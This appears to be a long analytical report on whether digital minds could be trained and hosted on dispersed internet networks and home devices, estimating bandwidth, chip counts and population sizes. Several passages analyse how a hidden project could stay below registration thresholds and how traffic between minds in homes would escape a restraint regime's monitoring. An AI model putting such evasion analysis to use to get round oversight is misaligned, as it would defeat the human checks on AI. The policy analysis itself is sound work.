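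The model did well for its size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, it scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which had trained on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% against LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, since the models learned from different data. An earlier internet run by Nous Research produced a 40-billion-parameter model that scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what guessing would achieve, so a model's size alone is weak evidence that a run has worked.

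The reported speeds of Covenant-72B are harder to accept. Lidin and colleagues state that each round took 20 minutes of computing and only 70 seconds of communication, on links limited to 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. They conclude that the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. But each site's compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, and with 20 sites, each has to download 19 updates. At 500 megabits a second, that would take about ten minutes. The figures would fit much better if the speeds were in megabytes, which are eight times larger, but most households have much slower links than that. Covenant-72B is good evidence that heavy compression works on a large model, but weaker evidence that such a model can be trained over ordinary connections.

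The best evidence about home equipment comes from Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model that Avraham and colleagues reported in July 2026. It trained on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. Contributors supplied 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, and Pluralis added a few of its own. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. The pooled chips did 63% as much training per unit of computing power as a conventional H100 cluster, and the model learned almost as well as a centrally trained one.

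Pluralis required contributors to have 200 megabits a second in both directions. In its tests at 50 and 100 megabits, machines more often failed to finish exchanging updates. An upload speed of 200 megabits is more than three times the American household average, so this run shows that home computers can do the work if they have faster connections than most homes.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model of 12 billion parameters across data centres in four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional methods over the same links. In this new version of DiLoCo, groups of chips called learners work independently, and a central program combines whatever updates have arrived instead of waiting for the slowest learner. A learner that fails can rejoin later.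 Learners can also use chips of different generations, which would make old hardware useful for longer. In simulations of training across eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism.

The table compares these four runs. For Pluralis-8B, the amount of computing comes from the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

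| Run | Parameters | Computing (FLOP) | Sites or machines | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 server sites | Approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 server sites at a time | Anyone with suitable servers |
| Google's four-region run (2026) | 12 billion | Unpublished | Data centres in four regions | Google |
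| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, mostly consumer | Anyone who met the requirements |

Both open runs relied on central components. Covenant-72B depended on a validator and on storage from Cloudflare. A service run by Pluralis decided which machines could join Pluralis-8B and which layers each would train. An authority that wanted to stop either run would have known whom to contact. The organisers also worked in public, and Pluralis displayed the number and locations of its machines on a website. A secret project would have to find contributors without that publicity.

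Reinforcement learning is easier to disperse, because the machines that generate a model's attempts for scoring can use a version that is a few updates old and needn't wait for the latest one. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing model of 32 billion parameters. Generating attempts took about four times as much computing as updating the model. But the company trained INTELLECT-3, a larger successor, in a centralised setting, as one would expect under the concentration view.

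### What dispersal costs

The main loss of efficiency comes from averaging many copies of the model that have drifted apart. Epoch AI estimates this loss from experiments by Charles and colleagues in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). Going from one node to eight had the same effect on the model as cutting the training computing by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much computing as a single data centre to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive.

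Newer results suggest that the penalty could be smaller. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, training with eight learners matched ordinary training for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. Results were slightly worse with 16 learners, though the researchers expect larger models and more training text to help. *SPICE* (2026) reports that its method, in which each machine exchanges fewer numbers with more of the others, limits the loss of quality as the number of copies grows. These results don't show what happens with thousands of copies. A rich developer could bear a sixfold penalty, but it would have to buy and house six times as many chips, which would give monitors more to find.

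Epoch AI's estimate that internet training runs could catch up with the largest models in five and a half years depends on the computation used in these runs continuing to grow about twentyfold a year, as it had since 2020. The 2026 runs don't fit that trend. Epoch AI put the largest internet runs of earlier years between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Covenant-72B falls inside that range, and Pluralis-8B falls below it. Two runs are too few to establish a slowdown, but the twentyfold growth started from a tiny base, and the next few twentyfold increases would require far more hardware than volunteers have supplied so far.

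Rahman put published results of this kind into a simulator and concludes that a determined developer could exceed the training thresholds now in force or under discussion while keeping every site below the proposed registration levels, though this would cost more than training in one place. The main efficiency estimates come from experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies training in parallel, which Rahman extrapolates by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of copies. He thinks the qualitative conclusion is robust, but warns that the exact values above 10^26 FLOP are substantially uncertain.

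Some of his assumptions favour the developer. He supposes that all machines report on time and that there is enough fresh text for the largest runs, which would need tens of trillions of tokens. Others work against the developer, since he usually expects methods to perform worse beyond their tested scale. He checked the simulator against Covenant-72B. That run tested his assumptions about model size, but it used no more than 20 sites per round, so it is weak evidence about runs with hundreds or thousands of copies. He cites its reported 94.5% chip utilisation as confirmation, but that figure doesn't fit the reported link speeds.

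On balance, people can already train medium-sized models over the internet, and the techniques would probably work at much larger scales. The evidence is stronger for server sites with fast business connections than for ordinary homes.

### Why training matters for digital minds

None of these projects set out to create a digital mind, so applying their results to one is an inference, which assumes that the mind would be a trained model of roughly this kind. If so, it would need to be trained only once, and each copy would then need only enough computing power to run.

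Training a large model takes far more computing than running a copy of it. A model does about three times as much arithmetic when it trains on a token as when it only processes the token, so the computing that trained Covenant-72B on 1.1 trillion tokens would be enough for the finished model to process about 3.3 trillion. If, for illustration, a mind of this size ran at ten tokens a second, that would keep about 10,000 copies running for a year. In practice the copies would need more chip time than this rough calculation implies, because chips that generate text one token at a time spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

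The inefficiency of dispersed training would therefore hardly matter to somebody who wanted a large population over a long period. Even if training took six times as much computing as in a data centre, it would still take far less than running a million copies for ten years. Separate copies have nothing to exchange, so a regime that hoped to detect a hidden project by its communications would have its best chance during training. A project that started from a published model would only have to adapt it, which Rahman considers easier to disperse than the initial training. A regime would therefore probably also have to control which models developers publish.

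Some forms of dispersed training might make a model harder to copy. In Pluralis's system, each contributor holds only some of the layers, and nobody ever has the whole model. Pluralis is also working on ways to prevent anyone from extracting it. A mind trained this way could perhaps run only on the network that produced it. Authorities might find a population of such minds easier to contain, but breaking up a network could destroy the minds that depend on it, which Saad's proposed legacy protections would presumably forbid.

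### What would settle the question

The most informative experiment would train a model of at least 70 billion parameters with several hundred copies in parallel, over household connections whose speeds the researchers measured and published, and then train the same model on the same data in one data centre for comparison. No existing run comes close on all of these points. Covenant-72B was large enough, but it was trained with few copies at powerful sites. Pluralis-8B was trained on home machines, but it is a small model. Google made careful comparisons, but only for small models and at most 16 learners.

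If the penalty stayed near 1.5 with hundreds of copies, the erosion view's claim that projects no longer need a single site would be fairly secure. If it rose towards six, or training became unstable, there would be a technical argument for the concentration view as well as the economic one. Secret runs would be harder to learn from, because successful ones would go unreported.

Even a clear answer about which models can be trained over ordinary internet connections would not establish how much training a digital mind requires. If 10^23 FLOP is enough, groups of strangers have already trained models on that scale. If a mind requires a thousand times as much training as Covenant-72B received, dispersed projects would probably need years to reach it. Researchers cannot yet say which is closer to the truth, because they have no agreed test for whether a model has experiences or interests.

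## Whether a population of minds can run on small sites and home devices

Running a trained model requires much less from a network than training one, though how much less depends on how the minds use the computers. If each mind fits on its own computer, the computers need to be connected only if the minds exchange messages. If a mind is too large for any one computer, several must work together on each step of its thinking, and the mind has to wait while data travels between them.

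Nearly all the measurements are of language models, which produce text one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. Nobody knows whether any language model is a digital mind, so the measurements show what home machines could run if minds need about as much computing as language models do. An emulated human brain would probably need far more computing.

### One mind on each machine

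A graphics card can run a model quickly only if the model fits in the card's own memory. The parameters take up most of that memory. The rest holds the key-value cache, a running record of the conversation that grows with every token the model reads or writes.

Memory also sets the speed. To produce a token, the card has to read nearly all the parameters once, and Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Parallax*, explain that at this stage it does little arithmetic compared with the amount it reads. Roughly, then:

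steps per second = memory bandwidth ÷ data read per step

Memory bandwidth is the number of gigabytes the card can read from its own memory each second. A card that reads 1,000 gigabytes a second can run a 20-gigabyte model at 50 tokens a second, which produces words more than ten times as fast as people speak. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token and run faster, but the card still has to hold every parameter in memory.

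In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best openly published models that fit on a single gaming card with the best models of any size. The best card then on sale to consumers, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost less than $2,500 and could run models that matched the leaders of 6 to 12 months before. The lag was 6.3 months on a composite index of intelligence tests, a little over 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on a site where users vote for the answer they prefer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG scored 74% in July 2025, when the best score by any model was 87%. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier.

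Epoch AI notes that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer. The estimate also assumes short conversations. With each parameter compressed to about 4 bits, the card can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters and only about 8,000 tokens of conversation, or perhaps 6,000 words. Models that reason at length average around 20,000 tokens of output. The cache for that many tokens would take up about half the card, leaving room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters.

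That estimate is more than a year old. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag of open models of any size at four months as of May 2026, but most of the leading open models are too large for one card. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecasts that a model running on a single RTX 5090 will match GLM 5.2, one of the largest open models of 2026, in about 18 months. This is one entrepreneur's guess from a conference talk, but it fits the pattern that Epoch AI found, with some extra delay.

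These tests measure ability, which may have little to do with having experiences or interests. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, avoids the question of experience by listing observable traits that make a system a candidate for moral consideration: consistent goals over time, a stable personality, general intelligence, and the ability to learn and to act in an environment. A system need not have all of them. He scores each trait from 1 to 3, adds the scores and squares the total, because he thinks the traits reinforce one another. A system that scores 2 on every trait gets 44% of the maximum. On such a scale, a population of small models would count for less than its size suggests, although Shiller admits that the criteria are vague and capture appearances.

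Several of the traits also require memory, because a mind that keeps its goals and learns from its past has to store that past. A home computer could save old conversations to its disk and bring back summaries, as many chatbots do, but a context of 8,000 tokens would hold only a small part of a long history. Current gaming cards can therefore run capable models for short stretches more easily than they can run persistent individuals.

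Whoever owns the machine also controls the software on it. In his survey of rules for models in use, Ansari finds that retraining a model can strip out restrictions built into it, while controls that a commercial platform applies from outside can survive retraining. A model on a home computer lacks those outside controls. If a developer had trained a published model to avoid behaving like a person, for example, a private owner could probably undo the training.

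### Minds that talk to one another

A population of minds that communicate in words would need network connections, but not fast ones. A token takes about four bytes to send as plain text. A mind that produced 50 tokens a second and sent them all would send 200 bytes, or 1,600 bits, each second. A typical home connection can upload about 60 million bits a second, according to Epoch AI, so more than 30,000 such minds could share one.

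A mind talking nonstop would need about 400 years to send as much data as one machine sends in a single uncompressed update when training a model like DeepSeek-V3.

A home internet connection could carry conversation even in large groups. If a mind listened to a thousand others at once, each producing 50 tokens a second, it would receive 1.6 million bits a second, about half a percent of an average American household's download speed. The mind's reading speed would become a limit long before the connection did. Sound and pictures would need more bandwidth, but households already make video calls over the same lines.

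Delay is also a minor problem at this speed. A message may take a tenth of a second to cross an ocean, and a mind writing 50 tokens a second produces only five tokens in that time. People hold conversations with longer delays than this. Communication would be a bigger obstacle for a population that wanted to merge what its members had learned, because it would have to exchange parameter updates, as machines do in training.

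A restraint regime would learn very little from the volume of network traffic, because a thousand minds in a thousand homes could form a society while exchanging less data in total than one household uses to stream an evening's television.

### One mind across several machines

Larger models don't fit on a single home graphics card, so several machines have to divide the layers between them, as in pipeline training. Each token depends on those before it, so the model normally can't start on one until it has finished the previous one. The time per token is therefore the sum of the machines' computing times and the time taken to send data between them.

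If a step involves four hops between machines and each hop takes 25 milliseconds, the hops take 100 milliseconds in total. The mind can then make at most 10 steps a second, however fast the machines' cards are.

Real machines also take time to read their parameters. If an 80-gigabyte model is spread over four cards, each reading 20 gigabytes at 1,000 gigabytes a second, reading takes 20 milliseconds per card and 80 in all. With network delay, a step takes 180 milliseconds, so the mind makes about 5.5 steps a second, compared with about 12.5 if the cards were in one room. Both speeds are faster than human speech.

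The effect of distance on a population is smaller than it appears from these figures. Each card in the example works for 20 milliseconds of every 180 and could work for other minds while it waits. Nine minds could take turns without slowing one another down if the cards had enough memory for nine conversations. Distance mainly makes each mind slower, and it reduces the number of minds only if the cards sit idle.

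Speculative decoding recovers some of the lost speed. A small model on one machine guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass, so one trip around the network can yield several tokens. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* estimates that this can double the speed of large models at no extra cost, but the estimate is for ordinary systems with fast links.

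### Networks that already do this

Petals, released in 2022, was the first well-known system of this kind. It let volunteers pool their graphics cards to run BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, and Borzunov and colleagues reported about one step a second on consumer cards. Tong and colleagues credit Petals with showing that volunteers could run large models together, but criticise it for assigning layers without an overall plan, so that the slowest machines often held up the rest.

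Most later work has gone into better planning. Sending data between machines can take much longer than computing on it, so a system built by Tong and colleagues, also called Parallax, keeps each chain of machines within one region and as short as possible. Every machine publishes its speed and its delays to other machines every second or two, and the system uses these figures to choose a chain for each request. On volunteers' machines, it produced on average 1.58 times as much text as earlier decentralised systems and cut delay by an average factor of 1.66. The models had up to tens of billions of parameters, considerably fewer than BLOOM.

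In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured how much distance slows a model divided between machines. They split a model of about 30 billion parameters between three gaming graphics cards, first in one data centre and then across Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, using Petals software both times. The cards handled 32 conversations at once. Moving data between the cards took 57.9 milliseconds over the internet, or 56.6% of the total time, compared with 10.1 milliseconds in the data centre, or 17.8%.

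Those percentages imply totals of about 102 and 57 milliseconds. The times appear to describe a whole step, since sending the 416 kilobytes that the test required would take about 10 milliseconds over the faster of the two internet links and 44 over the slower. If so, the dispersed cards made about 10 steps a second and the cards in the data centre about 18, with each step producing one token for each of the 32 conversations. Putting three states between the machines reduced the speed by a little under half, but each conversation still produced text faster than people speak.

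A single mind would lose less speed. Its 13-kilobyte share of the 416 kilobytes would cross both links in under 2 milliseconds. Most of the remaining delay would come from distance, which adds a few milliseconds between neighbouring states, and the mind might make close to 20 steps a second. A mind that spanned continents would be slower, as the 25-millisecond example shows.

The same 13 kilobytes hold a model's complete internal state for one token at the point where one machine hands over to the next. Sending that state at 50 tokens a second would take about 5 million bits a second, some 3,000 times as much as text but still under a tenth of a typical home upload speed. Two copies of the same model could in principle share these states as well as words over household lines, though whether they would still be two minds is an open philosophical question.

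Chen and colleagues then tried to reduce the delays with a new system, BloomBee. It puts more layers on each machine, compresses the data without loss, and leaves out machines whose connections are too slow. Their tests showed that ordinary speculative decoding can increase delays over slow links because the machines send every guess across the network, so BloomBee discards unpromising guesses before sending the rest. It produced up to 1.76 times as much text as two other decentralised systems, one of them Petals.

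Both groups compare their new systems with other decentralised systems, so the reported gains don't show how far such networks trail data centres. Chen and colleagues target jobs where nobody is waiting for an answer, such as processing large batches of documents. A hidden population would have no customers waiting either, and a slow mind might not find its own speed strange. Decentralised networks already do this kind of work. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, split a model between machines in the same way for SYNTHETIC-2, a project that generated artificial training data.

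### Brain emulations, speed and distance

A digital mind might instead be a detailed simulation of a particular human brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, estimates the computing power this would take at different levels of detail. Simulating the brain's neurons and the electrical pulses, or spikes, they send one another would take about 10^18 operations a second to run at human speed. Simulating the electrical behaviour within each neuron would take about 10^22. Sandberg and Bostrom did not know which level would be enough to preserve a mind.

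Even the lower figure equals about 1,000 H100s. Memory would also be an obstacle, because the human brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 connections. At one byte per connection, an emulation would fill the memory of roughly 3,000 to 30,000 gaming cards. Running it at a hundredth of human speed would reduce the computing power needed to about ten H100s, but it would need just as much memory.

An emulation that large would have to be spread over many machines, and slowing it down would make that easier. Nerve signals between distant parts of the brain take around 10 milliseconds or more to arrive. A network can hide its own delay inside that natural one, as long as the data arrives before the simulated signal is due. An emulation running at half speed has twice as long for every signal:

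greatest distance = signal speed × natural delay ÷ speed of the mind

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. The table applies the formula to a 10-millisecond signal within one brain, and to a conversation between two minds that would notice a lag of a tenth of a second, by their own sense of time, between speaking and hearing a reply. In the conversation, the signal has to travel both ways.

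| Speed of the mind, compared with a human | Greatest distance between two parts of one brain | Greatest distance between two minds in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 20,000 km | Anywhere on Earth |
| Same | 2,000 km | 10,000 km |
| 10 times | 200 km | 1,000 km |
| 1,000 times | 2 km | 10 km |
| 1,000,000 times | 2 m | 10 m |

The distances are shorter on real networks because cables take indirect routes and equipment adds delay. The distances in the column for a single brain also hold only if the machines divide the brain where its signals already travel far. Neighbouring neurons affect each other within about a millisecond, so placing them on different machines would shorten the distances at least tenfold.

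Bandwidth may be a tighter limit. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain. If each fibre carries one spike a second, and each spike takes 28 bits to identify its fibre, the traffic is about 5.6 billion bits a second. If half the fibres run in each direction, each side has to send about 2.8 billion bits a second, nearly fifty times what a typical home can upload. The emulation could run across two houses at about a fiftieth of human speed. Dividing it among thousands of houses would split far more connections between houses and slow it further. Emulations therefore seem poorly suited to home devices and much better suited to a few server sites with fast business lines.

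In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy run by emulated people, or ems, most of whom think around a thousand times faster than humans. He expects them to crowd into a few dense cities rather than disperse, partly because at that speed they would notice a lag when talking to others a modest distance away. A population hidden from a restraint regime might not have to compete for work as these ems do, so it would more plausibly resemble Hanson's retired ems. He expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, and retirees to live on at slower speeds because it is cheaper.

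Minds that run slowly have less experience per year, and whether that is morally better or worse depends on how well they fare. A million emulations running at a hundredth of human speed would have as much experience in a year as 10,000 people. A regime would treat them as a population the size of a large city if it counted individuals, but as a small town if it counted years of experience.

### Why data centres host more minds per chip

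Even if a model fits on a home graphics card, a data centre can run it more cheaply, because many conversations can share one copy of the parameters. The chip reads the parameters once per step and uses them for every conversation it is serving. As Tom's Hardware explains in an article on the InferenceMAX benchmark, a chip is therefore most productive when it serves many clients at once, although each may get slower service.

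By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 serving a single user leaves almost all of its arithmetic capacity idle. A model stored at 8 bits per parameter that filled the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory would have 80 billion parameters. Generating each token would require reading the whole memory, which takes 24 milliseconds, so the chip could produce 42 tokens a second. Each token would take about 160 billion operations, so one conversation would use about 0.3% of the arithmetic the chip can do at that precision. In principle, the chip could run some 300 conversations in the time it takes to run one.

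Memory limits how many minds a chip can host, because every conversation needs its own cache. The 40-billion-parameter model in Epoch AI's study of gaming cards takes up about 22 gigabytes, and its cache for a short conversation takes about 7. A gaming card with 32 gigabytes has room for one such conversation. An H100, a data-centre chip, has room for about eight and can serve them all at around 42 steps a second, close to the gaming card's speed with one. On this estimate, a data-centre chip hosts about eight times as many minds as a gaming card. More compact caches would let both host more, and the ratio would probably stay similar.

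Newer data-centre chips are likely to widen the gap. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent on a long task, with 262,000 tokens already in its cache and about 1,000 new tokens per request, according to the Russian-language news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* ("Total AI chip capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year", 2026). By this measure Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of its H200, from the previous generation, though the difference in raw arithmetic is much smaller.

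The index measures potential performance. When Epoch AI checked the index against the large open model Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted output. Epoch AI expects the next generation, Vera Rubin, to improve on the GB300 by a factor of about 2.2, so another eightfold jump may not come soon.

None of these figures concerns home devices, but a home device would struggle to hold the same workload in memory. At the rate in Epoch AI's study of gaming cards, a cache of 262,000 tokens would need about 230 gigabytes, seven times the card's memory. Many newer models store their caches more compactly, and an owner can move part of a cache to the computer's ordinary memory, though this slows the model down. A mind with a long working memory would still be much easier to host in a data centre, where the cache can be spread across many linked chips.

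Combining the eightfold estimate with the gains of newer chips suggests that a home card hosts between a tenth and a hundredth as many minds as a current data-centre chip. This range is a rough inference from separate measurements on different workloads, and it probably changes quickly. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity for agentic work grew 4.6-fold in a year in which its raw arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Population estimates based only on operations per second will therefore tend to undercount the minds that data centres can host.

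This inefficiency supports the concentration view for commercial populations. Shiller expects most digital minds to run on servers and people to reach them through ordinary computer interfaces. The inefficiency matters less to someone whose gaming computer is idle most of the day, since the card is already paid for and running one mind on it costs only electricity. A hidden population would need perhaps ten to a hundred times as many chips as a lawful one of the same size, but if it were spread across thousands of owners, each might need only the chip they already have.

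### Which minds to count

Counting minds becomes difficult when no single machine runs a whole conversation. A data centre, or a network like Parallax, may send one reply to one group of machines and the next to another. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), argues that whatever a user is talking to is therefore hard to identify with a piece of hardware, and he looks for it in something closer to the thread that joins the replies. Jonathan Birch, in *AI Consciousness* (2025), is more sceptical and regards the lasting partner in such a conversation as an illusion produced by separate bursts of processing, which may take place in different cities. If there is any experience, he thinks it might occur in brief flickers during those bursts, or belong to some deeper subject behind all the characters a model plays.

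These views would give very different totals for the same network. If a hundred conversations share one copy of a model spread over four homes, counting threads gives a hundred minds, counting copies gives one, and counting flickers gives an enormous number of very short-lived minds. Shiller faces the same problem with a cluster that serves a hundred "virtual friends", and he counts a hundred because he wants to know how many individuals people will seem to meet. An inspector who counted machines would find four, whichever view is right. Seizing one machine would stop all hundred conversations until another machine replaced it.

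### What would settle the question

The largest unknown is how small a digital mind can be, and measuring hardware will not settle it. If a model of 30 or 40 billion parameters could be a mind, homes can already host a population, though its members would have limited memory. If a mind needs the resources of an emulated brain running at human speed, dispersed populations will be confined to server sites for a long time. A theory of consciousness that set even a rough lower limit on size or memory would narrow this range more than any hardware benchmark.

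A useful test of the engineering questions would run one open model as a set of agents that keep their memories for several months, first on home computers over ordinary household connections and then in a data centre. It would record how many agents each chip supported, how fast they ran, how much they remembered and how much power they used. Part of the test should split single agents across several homes, because Chen and colleagues timed the effect of distance using a batch of 32 conversations on lines that were mostly faster than a household's upload.

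Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, announced in 2026 that it would extend its benchmarks late that year from data centres to consumer and workstation machines running open models. Its tests cover throughput, delay, cost and power use. If the company uses the same models at both scales, the results would replace the estimate of a tenth to a hundredth with measured ratios.

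## How much computing lies outside large facilities, and how many minds it could hold

If a home computer can hold one mind, the size of a hidden population depends mostly on how many such computers someone could bring together. Analysts count the chips in large data centres fairly carefully but know much less about gaming computers, phones and small server rooms, which matter more to a population that avoids large facilities.

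Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the debate would benefit from a precise estimate of the computing power that people could pool from consumer graphics cards and from small and medium-sized clusters, but they left that work to others. Nobody seems to have published one since, so a rough estimate has to be assembled from separate figures of uneven quality.

### The world's AI chips

In December 2025 Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The largest site held about 300,000, or less than 2% of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running, since chips take some months to install. The largest site, Amazon's campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, then held about 500,000. That is 3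 to 4% of the chips in operation, a larger share than before but still small.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that most of its estimates could be about 1.5 times too high or too low. It converts chips into H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed, while the calculations below use 16-bit speed. Using 8-bit speed instead would double every population estimate that depends on AI chips.

The stock is growing quickly. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) found that it had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The pace has slowed a little because the 2023 surge in sales has passed. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth in the total stock that Li measured, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by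 the end of 2025 would have grown to more than 30 million by mid-2026. In August 2026, *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) gave a lower figure, citing Epoch AI, of about 20 million chips in data centres, with a projected 200 million by the end of 2028. The lower figure may be a count of physical chips, or may be based on older data.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The other 29% comes to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, but some of these are in large facilities, including about 550,000 in xAI's two Memphis data centres. If the five companies keep hardly any chips at small sites, as seems likely, fewer than 6 million H100-equivalents were outside large facilities, and perhaps far fewer. Nobody has published a breakdown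 by site size.

Ownership may become more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic use 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI chips, and in a deliberately naive illustration from Epoch AI, their combined share grows by a third each year, reaching about 80% within five years. But the illustration also assumes that the world's stock of AI computing triples every year, making it 243 times larger after five years. Everyone else's 20% would then be about 60 times as much computing as they have today. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can continue for long without an economic transformation. Even so, the leaders' share, the main statistic cited for the concentration view, can rise while the computing available to everyone else grows enormously.

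### How much of it is idle

Epoch AI thinks a significant fraction of AI chips could be idle for long periods, but does not put a number on it. *The Model Parking Tax* (2026), a paper about the electricity chips waste while idle, assumes that data-centre chips are idle 35% of the time. It takes that figure from another source and treats it as one of the main uncertainties in its results. If the figure holds for the chips in service at the end of 2025, 4 to 6 million H100-equivalents were idle on average.

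Spare capacity has probably shrunk since then. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the supply of chips to produce it, and Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a graphics chip rose about 30% in 2026. An idle chip in someone else's data centre is also of little use to a hidden population unless the owner cooperates or fails to notice.

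### Gaming cards, processors and phones

The usual counts leave out home equipment. Epoch AI excludes gaming cards from its count of Nvidia's AI chips, and Shiller considers only chips made for data centres. Shiller admits that this probably underestimates the computing power available if most digital minds run locally. He expects data-centre chips to do most of the computing anyway, because their owners can keep them in use more of the time.

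The only count of home graphics cards available for this report is poor. According to *Lattice* (2026), a paper that presents a new cryptocurrency, the world has roughly 10 to 20 million graphics cards suitable for mining, and 4 to 5 billion ordinary processors in desktops, laptops and servers. The paper gives no visible source for either number, and a low count of graphics cards supports its argument for a currency that people mine on ordinary processors. The true number of gaming cards could well be several times larger.

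Baker and colleagues treat 100 high-end gaming cards as equal to 33 H100s. If all 10 to 20 million cards in the *Lattice* count were that good, together they would equal 3.3 to 6.6 million H100s, or between a sixth and a third of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. But most cards are not that good. Folding@home, a volunteer project described below, got only about 8 × 10^12 operations a second out of its average graphics card, less than a hundredth of an H100's speed. At that rate, the cards in the *Lattice* count would equal 80,000 to 160,000 H100s. The cards people own today are probably better than Folding@home's were in 2020, but the true figure could lie almost anywhere between those two estimates.

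Ordinary processors add little computing power. Those in Folding@home averaged about 3 × 10^10 operations a second each, so four or five billion of them would match 120,000 to 150,000 H100s, less than 1% of the AI chips sold.

Phones are harder to assess. *Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge* (2025) proposes training AI models on the spare computing of phones and laptops that have AI accelerators, which are small processors built for AI arithmetic. It counts billions of suitable devices and claims that a subset of them could match a cloud data centre if their owners had the right incentives. Earlier researchers studied using phones while they charge. A billion phones could match 1% of the world's AI chips if each supplied about 160 billion operations a second, and manufacturers rate recent phone accelerators at trillions of operations a second. But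 a phone has much less memory than a gaming card, so phones could supply a lot of arithmetic to a population of very small minds and almost none to a population of large ones.

### What volunteers and miners have pooled

An inventory of devices shows how much computing exists, but it is a poor guide to how much of it the owners could be persuaded to share. Two existing networks give some idea.

Volunteers lend their computers to Folding@home to simulate how proteins move, which helps researchers look for drugs. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second, which Epoch AI notes was more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. Kryś and colleagues estimate that it had about 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million ordinary processors, and that the graphics cards did around 94% of the work. They caution against converting its raw speed directly into AI terms,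 because AI workloads are very different.

The peak came early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when many people had a strong reason to help, so it is probably near the upper end of what an unpaid appeal can achieve. But gaming cards have improved a great deal since, and 280,000 volunteers with the high-end cards in Baker and colleagues' comparison would now provide the equivalent of about 92,000 H100s instead of roughly 2,400.

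Bitcoin shows how much computing equipment payment can attract. Its miners use purpose-built machines to compete for a reward by solving mathematical puzzles. Epoch AI values their equipment at about $30 billion. One mining company says it costs $30 million to install enough machines to make 10^18 guesses a second, and Epoch AI multiplies that cost by about 943 to match the rate of the whole network. The result is a replacement cost, since it prices all the equipment as though it were new and bought on that company's terms.

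Bitcoin mining machines can't run an AI model, so the network holds no minds. It is also a poor example of computing in people's homes, since its machines are in a few thousand industrial facilities, according to *Lattice*. It matters as a measure of how much money a network with no central owner can attract. Epoch AI estimates that $30 billion would buy an AI site of about one gigawatt, which would hold roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents. Matching Folding@home's peak speed with H100s would cost about $75 million at the 2025 price, 400 times less.

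Networks that pool computers for AI are much smaller so far. The largest that Epoch AI found active in December 2025 was Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B. It achieved about 9 × 10^17 operations a second, about 1/300 of the rate of a leading data centre.

### From computing to minds

A simple formula turns any of these pools into a population:

number of minds = pooled computing × share in use ÷ computing per mind

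Pooled computing is the combined peak speed of all the machines. The share in use is the fraction of that speed that goes to running minds. It falls when machines are switched off or doing something else, and when their memory can't supply data fast enough, which is a particular problem for home devices. Computing per mind is the number of operations per second one mind needs.

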